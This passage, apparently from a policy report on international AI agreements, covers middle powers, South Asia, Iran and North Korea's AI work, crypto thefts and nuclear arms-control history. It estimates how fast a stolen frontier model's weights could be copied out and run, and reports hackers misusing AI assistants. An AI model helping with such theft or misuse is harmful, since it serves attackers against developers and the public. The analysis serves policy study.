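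Washington can also cut off foreign access to the models themselves. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to end all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on American decisions for access to frontier AI.

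A country that hosts data centres has some power over an agreement, since foreign inspectors can't enter them without its consent. The United States can order Microsoft to obey a training limit in Abu Dhabi, but it has less direct control over the Emirati firm G42 once the chips have arrived. The host country could also seize a data centre or copy the models stored there, though it would probably receive no more American chips afterwards.

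### India and Pakistan

SIPRI estimated in January 2025 that India had about 180 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170. These arsenals are small next to Russia's, but the two countries are neighbours and a missile can cross between them in minutes. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead, nobody was hurt, and Pakistan did not fire back. An AI warning system would have been trained on almost no similar events.

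Pakistan has been more vocal than India about AI in nuclear command. At the UN Security Council in November 2026, it called for nuclear decisions to stay under human control and warned that military AI leaves less time for human judgment, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026). Haberler's *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that Pakistan's envoy, Syed Haider Shah, also said states must never use AI to target nuclear command systems. Such a ban would go further than the 2024 US–Chinese statement. It would probably help Pakistan more than India, which has a much larger military budget to spend on surveillance and targeting.

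India matters to a training limit too. By late 2025 its government's AI programme offered researchers and companies about 38,000 GPUs. In theory these could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three months, but they are of mixed types and spread over many providers. India would also object to a limit in principle. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN in September 2026 that each nation has the right to develop its own models.

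India and Pakistan lean towards different AI powers. India has joined Pax Silica, while Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan backs China's initiative for AI cooperation. A promise about nuclear command could begin between the two rivals themselves. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack those sites, and they did so in 2026 even though they had fought each other the previous May.

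### Iran

Iran can't train a frontier model and supplies no chips or chipmaking machines, so it matters mainly for the damage it can do. It sold Russia Shahed-136 attack drones in 2022 and then helped Russia produce them as the Geran-2. The drone's design was Iran's most important contribution to the war in Ukraine. Investigators who opened the Iranian drones found mostly American electronics, despite decades of sanctions. Iran may not be able to obtain 30,000 H100 chips the same way, but it can share what it has learned about evading sanctions with other outliers.

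In 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. American officials attributed the attack to Iran. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the government-backed hackers it had identified, largely for research and for writing deceptive messages.

Data centres in the Gulf are within range of Iranian missiles and drones. An attack on two Saudi oil sites in September 2019 briefly halved the country's oil production. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. An agreement that moved a large share of the world's permitted AI training to the Gulf would give Iran more ways to disrupt it.

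### What other governments want

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) lists some of the requests. Turkey wants a UN convention on AI. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, and South Korea proposed a global hub to share the benefits of AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked AI to their minerals, which lets them claim to be suppliers too, though their claim is weaker than ASML's.

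Few of these governments asked for a limit on frontier AI, and some opposed one. Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Many states would therefore have little reason to join an agreement that only restricted AI, and more reason to join one that also gave them access to existing models and computing power.

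### Coalitions of middle powers

Several governments hope to gain influence by acting together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed cooperation among democratic middle powers at Davos in January 2026. Emerson's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* (2026) argues that the EU would have to play a major part. A month after Carney's proposal, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, called for AI collaboration without the United States and China, according to ThePrint's *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration* (2026).

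The most concrete step so far is an appeal that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was first signed by 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The signatories include the Netherlands, an important supplier, and two Gulf states, Bahrain and the Emirates, the latter an important host. These states have at least accepted the idea of outside checks. Japan, South Korea, India and Pakistan were not among the first signatories.

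Money is the main obstacle to a coalition that wants its own frontier models. According to Brookings, private AI investment in 2025 was almost $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, which no group of middle powers could match. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

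Winter-Levy recommends that these countries seek positions in the supply chain that the leaders can't do without. Such a position would be valuable in almost any future, especially if the leaders pulled far ahead and restricted access to their best systems. The Dutch case is evidence against relying on one, but it involved only one ally acting alone. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, the United States would find them much harder to replace. They would still have trouble withstanding retaliation, because all four rely on American military protection.

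A coalition is therefore more likely to shape how an agreement works than to force the leading AI states into one. For example, its members could supply inspectors who work for neither Washington nor Beijing, or agree on what counts as an AI incident. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, similarly sees technologically capable "swing states" as possible brokers between the great powers.

### A small club or wide membership

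Scher and colleagues would put only the United States and China on the council that runs their proposed agreement, at least at first, because rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to approve. That matters for a compute limit, which the parties might have to lower repeatedly as algorithms improve. But they also want nearly every country to join the agreement, since a ban on training works only if it applies everywhere.

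The Trump administration favours small arrangements in practice. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Within two days, the United States had agreed with China alone on an incident channel.

Secrecy is another advantage of a small group, because verification can expose commercial and military secrets. But it also meant that nobody outside the American and Dutch governments could check what they had agreed in their unpublished deal of January 2023. When ASML kept shipping machines to China after the deal, one former American official thought the Dutch commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood".

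Supporters of wide membership begin with AI's risks. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same Security Council meeting that no country can contain these risks alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, concluded that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. Having no AI companies would not protect Barbados from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control.

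The United States was absent when G20 leaders adopted a declaration covering AI in Johannesburg in November 2025. India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia had a large part in its digital sections. In the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, Konstantinos Komaitis argues that such norms last once governments have built them into standards and institutions, so the United States may later have to follow rules it did not write. That seems optimistic for frontier AI, since the declaration is not binding and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power.

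Enforcement is a stronger reason than influence to include these states, because chips and stolen models can end up anywhere. Fairness is a good reason to give every state a hearing and access to the evidence, but giving each one a veto would let the least willing government decide how much protection everyone else gets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Wide membership would slow talks on such a ban much less than talks on a training limit, because few governments would openly defend a right to use AI for that purpose.

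### Who is needed, and when

The parties to a limit on frontier training need the supplier states from the start, though more for their export licences and customer checks than for their votes. The Dutch case suggests that the United States can secure this cooperation by applying pressure. An agreement would last longer if the suppliers also had some say, since a strict limit would reduce their sales. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have to admit inspectors before G42 and Humain have enough chips for a prohibited training run.

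| Agreement | Needed at the start | Can join later | Only need to refrain from helping violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training, limit of 10^26 FLOP | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as suppliers; the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as hosts | India | Pakistan, Iran and most others |
| AI in nuclear command | None of these states | India and Pakistan, preferably together | All others, by not interfering with command systems |
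| Autonomous weapons | Rivals that expect to fight each other, in regional agreements | Other makers and exporters, including Iran | Suppliers of components |
| Misuse | None, if the United States and China control access to the strongest models | States willing to share evidence and prosecute | All others, by not sheltering offenders |

The parties to a training limit can wait to include India only as long as its chips remain scattered and the limit stays high. If they lowered the limit to 10^24 FLOP, they would need India and dozens of other countries to join much sooner.

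An agreement among the United States, China and Russia on nuclear command would still be useful without India and Pakistan, but it would do little for South Asia. Neither India nor Pakistan is likely to bind itself unless the other does.

Iran only needs to avoid helping others break a limit on AI training, but its record gives little reason to expect that it would hold back. Its drone deal with Russia, for example, brought it money and an ally.

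## North Korea's capabilities and its place in arms control

North Korea is poorer and more isolated than Iran, but its hackers steal far more, and SIPRI estimated in January 2025 that it had about 50 nuclear warheads. It is also the best-known outlier state in arms control. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it, and tested its first bomb less than four years later.

### Research and chips

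North Korean scientists have worked on AI since the 1990s. Hyuk Kim surveyed their journals and state media in *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, a Washington research programme on the country. Much of the scientists' work dealt with practical problems such as forecasting droughts or monitoring turbines at hydroelectric dams. The government founded an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have added AI programmes since 2018.

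A 2022 paper on war games came closer to military use. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward depended on winning the battle, how many of its shells hit the enemy, and how long it survived. Kim infers that the work was intended for small artillery battles. The paper shows interest in military AI, but it is weak evidence that the army has a useful system.

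Kim also warns that North Korean researchers could use cloud computing to rent chips abroad, because sanctions mainly cover physical goods. UN Security Council Resolution 2321 of 2016 restricts scientific cooperation with the country. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) examines ties with foreign researchers that continued despite the resolution.

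South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank, has since analysed newer university papers and concluded that North Korea probably has working facial recognition, speech synthesis and visual tracking. According to the Human Rights Foundation's summary of the findings, most of the hardware dates from 2016 to 2018 or consists of smuggled second-hand chips. *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* lists one model as the "RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so the INSS probably meant the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018.

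In November 2026 North Korean state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, apparently the country's first. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). Dupré (2026) reports in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* that an on-screen warning forbids political and "uncultured" questions. The footage doesn't show whether the developers trained the model themselves or adapted a foreign open-weight one, which would have been much easier.

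### Drones and torpedoes

North Korean leader Kim Jong Un watched a test in March 2025 of attack drones that state media said used AI. A year later, QOSHE's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) reported that a party congress had made AI official policy for every branch of the armed forces. In October 2026, state media announced a test of an AI-equipped torpedo, the Zam-2.0, but released no pictures (Sokolin, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kim opened the country's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones and demanded "absolute superiority" in the technology.

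Nearly all of this evidence comes from North Korean state media. Ukrainian engineers have opened Russian drones and found AI modules, but nobody has published a similar examination of a North Korean drone said to use AI. A drone that hits a parked vehicle on a test range may have flown to preset coordinates. The claims are still plausible, because the hardware for following a target is cheap and small.

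Sanctions apparently made it hard for North Korea to get genuine American and European missile parts, but did not stop it from building missiles. The British group Conflict Armament Research examined the wreckage of North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine and found many counterfeits of these parts (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine*).

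### Stolen cryptocurrency

Whoever holds the secret keys to a cryptocurrency account can move the money, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Hackers therefore often begin by deceiving someone who works with the keys or the software that handles them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers infected the computer of a developer at a company that made wallet software for the exchange Bybit. Bybit's managers then approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the exchange lost $1.5 billion.

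On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). Condon's *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed this theft and another to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

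| Year | Stolen by North Korean hackers (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.4 |
| 2022 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| 2023 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 2.0 |
| 2026, including Binance | 7.4 |

The figures up to 2025 are estimates by the analysis company Chainalysis, which has revised some of them. The last figure comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The totals depend heavily on individual thefts. The Bybit theft accounted for three quarters of the 2025 total, and without the Binance theft the 2026 total would be about $1 billion.

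The Binance theft equals 22 percent of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025, according to Lee's *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). But the hackers can't spend all of it. Companies froze about $2.8 billion within two days, according to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), and laundering the rest is slow and expensive.

How much AI contributed is uncertain. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that researchers told Bloomberg AI may be helping the hackers choose their targets. Reddy's *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (2026) reports that Google found a suspected North Korean group had exploited AI coding assistants to spread malicious software at cryptocurrency companies. Account bans can't stop hackers from running language models on their own computers, and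 another group, Kimsuky, has set up tools to do so, according to the South Korean security company Genians in Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026).

AI has probably made North Korea's hackers faster rather than given them new abilities. *The Offline Turn*, by the anonymous blogger cyberwarrior76, reaches this conclusion from thirty months of reports by technology companies. Earlier thefts support it, since North Korea stole around half a billion dollars in 2018, years before language models could write useful programs.

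### IT workers with AI assistants

Several thousand North Korean programmers, many of them in China and Russia, work remotely for foreign companies under false names. An accomplice in the United States often receives the company's laptop and keeps it connected, so the worker seems to be logging in from there. Christina Chapman of Arizona ran such a "laptop farm" and helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

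The programmers hand nearly 90 percent of their pay to the government, which earns hundreds of millions of euros a year from them, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts*. North Korea is still sending more programmers abroad. The Insider relays a report that it sent about ten teams of 15 to the Chinese border city of Dandong.

Language models help these workers get and keep their jobs. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts producing fake résumés, cover letters and references in ways that resembled the North Korean scheme. That August, Anthropic reported that workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the daily work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. Anthropic noted that the regime used to need years to train each worker, and that AI has removed much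 of that limit.

38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes a job interview in which a North Korean worker copied live subtitles of the interviewer's questions into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in him that day, all with jobs in AI development. The account rests on one investigator's unpublished observations, so outsiders can't check it. If it is typical, some of these workers are trying to get inside AI companies. 38 North says a few have permission from their superiors to steal technology.

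### Whether it could train, steal or misuse a model

North Korea almost certainly can't train a frontier model at home. An RTX 2070 performs at best about 6 × 10^13 operations a second, roughly a seventeenth of an H100's peak speed. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months would take more than 500,000 of these cards, which would draw over 90 megawatts, not counting cooling. Each card also has too little memory to work well on a large model.

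North Korea could afford better chips. The roughly $3.6 billion from Binance that nobody had frozen would buy more than 110,000 H100s at the 2025 price, over three times the number needed for that run. But the country would have to bring thousands of servers across a border that China controls or past foreign navies. Running 32,000 H100s takes 45 megawatts, about 1.5 percent of North Korea's average electricity output, and the government could supply that only by taking power from other users. Satellite images would probably show the new power lines and cooling equipment.

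Renting chips abroad through front companies is more realistic. The same run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or around $175 million at $2.50 an hour. North Korea could easily afford that, but a cloud company would have to overlook an unknown customer renting 32,000 chips for three months.

Stealing a model would be much easier than training one. An intruder could copy out a trillion-parameter model, about a terabyte, in 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the copying would take about three months, giving the company more time to notice. Two servers with eight H100s each, costing about half a million dollars, could then run the model for a team of hackers, though not for millions of users.

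No AI company has publicly reported losing a frontier model to North Korea. But North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, so it would be unwise to assume that AI companies are safe. North Korean workers have also threatened to publish an employer's confidential files unless it paid them. If they stole a frontier model and did the same, they could badly damage an AI agreement without using the model themselves.

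North Korea already misuses public models, and its earlier attacks show how much harm it can do with other people's software. In April 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, North Korean hackers had built one into WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. A stolen frontier model could reach North Korea in the same way if someone published it.

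Even a modest model would help North Korea's hackers avoid ordinary mistakes, such as spelling errors that any current chatbot would correct. In February 2016 they tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank but got away with $81 million, partly because a misspelling of "foundation" in one transfer made another bank suspicious.

For North Korea, a limit on training is the least important part of an agreement. As with Russia, the limit would do nothing about misuse, and it would help against theft only if the agreement also required good security.

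### The Agreed Framework and withdrawal from the treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency first checked its declarations in 1992. Their samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the notice ran out.

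The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its working reactor at Yongbyon, its plant for separating plutonium, and the construction of two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power stations that were less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first station was ready.

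The freeze worked for eight years. Inspectors at Yongbyon monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for around five bombs. North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

But the inspectors were watching plutonium, and North Korea was secretly working on enriched uranium, the other bomb material, with centrifuge technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The Americans were also late with oil shipments and with the power stations, where builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing one. That October, American officials confronted North Korea about the uranium. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, because it had already served the rest of its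 notice period in 1993.

Critics of the framework say that North Korea was always going to cheat. Defenders reply that Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of a uranium programme that was still years from producing a bomb, and they seem to be right about that. North Korea soon separated the plutonium in the 8,000 rods, and its first bomb probably contained some of it. After North Korea withdrew from the treaty, the agency referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

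### The Six-Party Talks

In August 2003, China began hosting a new set of talks with the United States, Russia, Japan and the two Koreas. The talks included every neighbour with influence over North Korea, so the North could not easily play one off against another. In September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes and to return to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

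That same month, the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. China and Russia, angry at the test, voted for sanctions.

The talks recovered with Russia's help. In 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon but first wanted its $25 million back, and commercial banks were afraid to handle the money. Russia's central bank transferred it to a bank in the Russian Far East where North Korea had an account. North Korea then shut down the reactor, and in June 2008 it blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras.

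The talks broke down over verification. The other governments wanted a written right to take samples, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made, but North Korea refused. After the Security Council condemned its rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea quit the talks for good and expelled the inspectors again. It carried out its second nuclear test the next month. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, which foreign intelligence agencies had apparently missed.

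### Sanctions and the Russian veto

North Korea carried out four more nuclear tests between 2013 and September 2017, the last with a yield of more than 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Security Council unanimously tightened its sanctions after each test. By the end of 2017 the sanctions banned North Korea's main exports and capped its oil imports, and in 2018 its exports fell by 86 percent, according to South Korea's trade agency.

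The pressure may have helped bring Kim to meetings with Donald Trump in 2018 and 2019. At Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the Council lifted its most damaging sanctions. Trump wanted more, and the talks collapsed. By then North Korea already had nuclear weapons, so the sanctions had to make it give them up, which is much harder than stopping it from building them.

Sanctions also work only if North Korea's neighbours enforce them. China accounts for about 95 percent of its legitimate trade, according to DW's *How China keeps North Korea's economy alive* (2026). In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions for the first time. On 28 March 2024 Russia alone vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the existing ones since 2009. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia said the sanctions were outdated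 and should have an end date. It also had a more direct interest in ending the panel, which was investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons in violation of the sanctions.

The sanctions are still in force, but the UN no longer has a body of independent experts to report violations. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a substitute. In its first report, in May 2025, the team said that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million shells and rockets in 2024. Its second report, that October, covered North Korean hackers and IT workers.

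The substitute shows that a group of willing states can replace much of a monitoring body's research but not its authority. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so their governments could not easily dismiss its findings as Western propaganda. The new team's 11 members are the United States and ten of its allies and close partners. Russia could use the same veto to block enforcement of an AI agreement that relied on the Security Council, even if it had supported the agreement at first.

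### The treaty with Russia

Vladimir Putin and Kim signed a treaty in Pyongyang in June 2024 in which their countries promised to help each other if attacked. Article 10 lists AI among the fields for joint research. Resolution 2321 would not necessarily stop such research. In fields other than nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, it lets the cooperating state decide for itself that the work will not help North Korea's weapons programmes, as long as it notifies the UN.

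The best evidence of Russian technical help concerns missiles. North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian upgrades made them more accurate and less likely to fail in flight, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026). Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in June 2025 that Russia had also agreed to help North Korea produce Geran-type attack drones. North Korean soldiers who fought for Russia have probably learned a lot about drone warfare, according to experts quoted in ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026).

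There is no comparable public evidence that Russia has supplied North Korea with AI chips or advanced models, and Russia has too few chips itself. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that North Korean diplomats collect intelligence in Russia and China, including on AI, which suggests that neither partner gives North Korea everything it asks for.

Russia's influence over North Korea may not last. The INSS expects the North Korean economy to slow once Russia needs fewer weapons (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea’s surprising economic success will be short-lived, report suggests*). North Korea would then depend even more on China, the only country that both takes part in the AI talks and could enforce rules on North Korea.

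### How far the nuclear lesson applies to AI

The nuclear negotiations did best where inspectors could watch a large, visible site. They failed where North Korea could work in secret, and where one side could stop keeping its part of the deal. Inspectors could watch large chip clusters much as they watched the reactor at Yongbyon, but they could not watch finished models this way.

| | Plutonium | Large chip clusters | Model weights |
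|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs a reactor and a separation plant | Needs more chips from a few factories | Copying takes hours and costs almost nothing |
| Hiding it | The material is easy to hide, but the reactor is not | Hard, because of the size and the electricity | Easy, on a portable drive |
| Getting it back | Possible if inspectors can account for every kilogram | Possible, by removing the chips | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
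| How long it stays dangerous | Thousands of years | Several years | Until defenders catch up, perhaps a few years |

An agreement on model weights has to rely on preventing theft, because inspectors cannot seal a leaked model the way the Agreed Framework could reseal 8,000 fuel rods after a violation. North Korea has also sold its nuclear expertise. It helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel destroyed in September 2007, while North Korea was negotiating in Beijing about giving up its own. If North Korea stole a model, it could sell copies to several buyers and still keep the original.

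The eight-year freeze on plutonium only delayed North Korea's bomb, which was as dangerous in 2006 as it would have been in 1994. A stolen AI model, by contrast, loses some of its value as companies release better models and use them to fix the weaknesses that the old one could exploit. But if the leading powers froze frontier AI development, a stolen model would remain among the best in the world for as long as the freeze lasted.

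North Korea is also only one case, and an extreme one. Its government kept working on the bomb through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, because it believed nuclear weapons would keep it in power. It has no such reason to want a frontier model, since it already has a nuclear deterrent. But it has a strong financial reason to keep hacking, so it might accept a limit on training that it could not exceed anyway and still refuse to give up its hackers.

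The prospects for any bargain are poor at present. Kim said in February 2026 that he was open to talks if the United States dropped its demand for denuclearisation, and by the end of June Trump had not suggested dropping it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 30, 2026* (2026). Talks about AI alone would not have to settle that dispute, but North Korea would probably ask in return for relief from sanctions, which also make it harder for the country to buy chips.

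## How an agreement can deal with states that stay out

The parties to an AI agreement could offer sanctions relief and other incentives to North Korea or another state that stays out. They could also restrict its trade, keep chips from it, sabotage its projects or bomb its data centres. The harsher measures endanger the parties too, so they are worth considering only where milder ones fail.

A state that stays out can cause problems for an agreement even if it never builds dangerous AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its post *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) points out that the parties have to pay to monitor every country outside the agreement. AI researchers who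 dislike the limits can move to those countries, and companies there can undercut competitors that pay for safety checks. Those competitors may then lobby their own governments against joining.

### Rewards for joining

MIRI's proposed agreement would give members supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters and have richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power.

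Computing time would be a cheap reward. At $2.50 an hour each, 1,000 H100 chips cost about $22 million a year. The parties could lend that many to each of 100 countries for $2.2 billion a year, less than a third of 1% of what five American companies expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. The parties could also offer security, such as early access to models that find flaws in a country's software before hackers do.

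Sharing technology has backfired before. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. India, for instance, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

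Lending computing time is safer than exporting a reactor, because the chips stay in the lender's data centre and the lender can cut off a user who breaks the rules. But the lender's control also makes the offer less attractive. Governments that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, on the US government's orders, may want something the US can't cut off.

A reward also has to be worth more than the state gains by staying out. Many of the governments that asked at the UN for affordable access to AI might accept $22 million of computing time a year. North Korea's hackers took almost 300 times as much, about $6.36 billion, from Binance in October 2026.

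### Trade on conditions

Parties can also make trade depend on following the rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country had put minimum safety standards into law and could enforce them. One such standard might be a licence for training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Certified countries would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to import products whose supply chains include AI from them.

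Punishing an outsider also hurts the country that does it, so each party would rather leave the job to the others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, and a country that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and the parties would have to organise to prevent it. This could fail if one or two very large markets left, because the others might prefer trading with them to keeping their certificates.

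The proposal borrows from aviation and banking. The UN's aviation agency audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a blacklist of countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent by 2022, but nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented. Years on the blacklist have not changed North Korea's behaviour. Politics also affects who goes on the list. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist it.

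The Montreal Protocol has the best-known trade measures against non-parties. It banned parties from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties and from importing their refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. South Korea, a large exporter of such products, joined in 1992. The protocol also asked the parties to consider banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 the parties decided that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not have told such a board from any other.

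An import ban on goods made with uncertified AI would run into the same difficulty, since a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. Banning AI services from outside the agreement, as MIRI suggests, would be easier, because a government can at least stop its own companies from paying for them.

Since April 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its parties from trading with non-parties in certain chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. One of these chemicals, thiodiglycol, is used in inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. The prospect of this ban helped persuade the United States to join. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate, which approved the convention five days before it took effect in 1997. But Egypt and North Korea never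 joined. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack, and inspectors later found that it had continued to use chemical weapons.

Conditional trade therefore works best on states that sell the parties a lot of the goods and services it covers. India, which exports more than $100 billion of software and IT services a year, would find it hard to stay uncertified. Russia mostly exports oil, gas, metals and grain, so a ban on its AI products would hardly hurt it. The scheme would also do nothing about Russia's drones or the GRU's hackers. It leaves out military and intelligence AI because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and harder.

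International trade law is probably not a serious obstacle to trade restrictions on states that stay out. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions for safety and national security if they are not arbitrary or a disguised way to protect domestic companies. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the security exception to restrict Ukrainian goods in transit, so Russia would struggle to object in principle.

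### Chip denial and sanctions

Chip denial needs only a few suppliers, but all of them have to take part. Members of existing export control groups try not to sell to buyers that another member has refused. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo, known as CoCom, on sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke it by selling the Soviet Union equipment that helped to make quieter submarine propellers.

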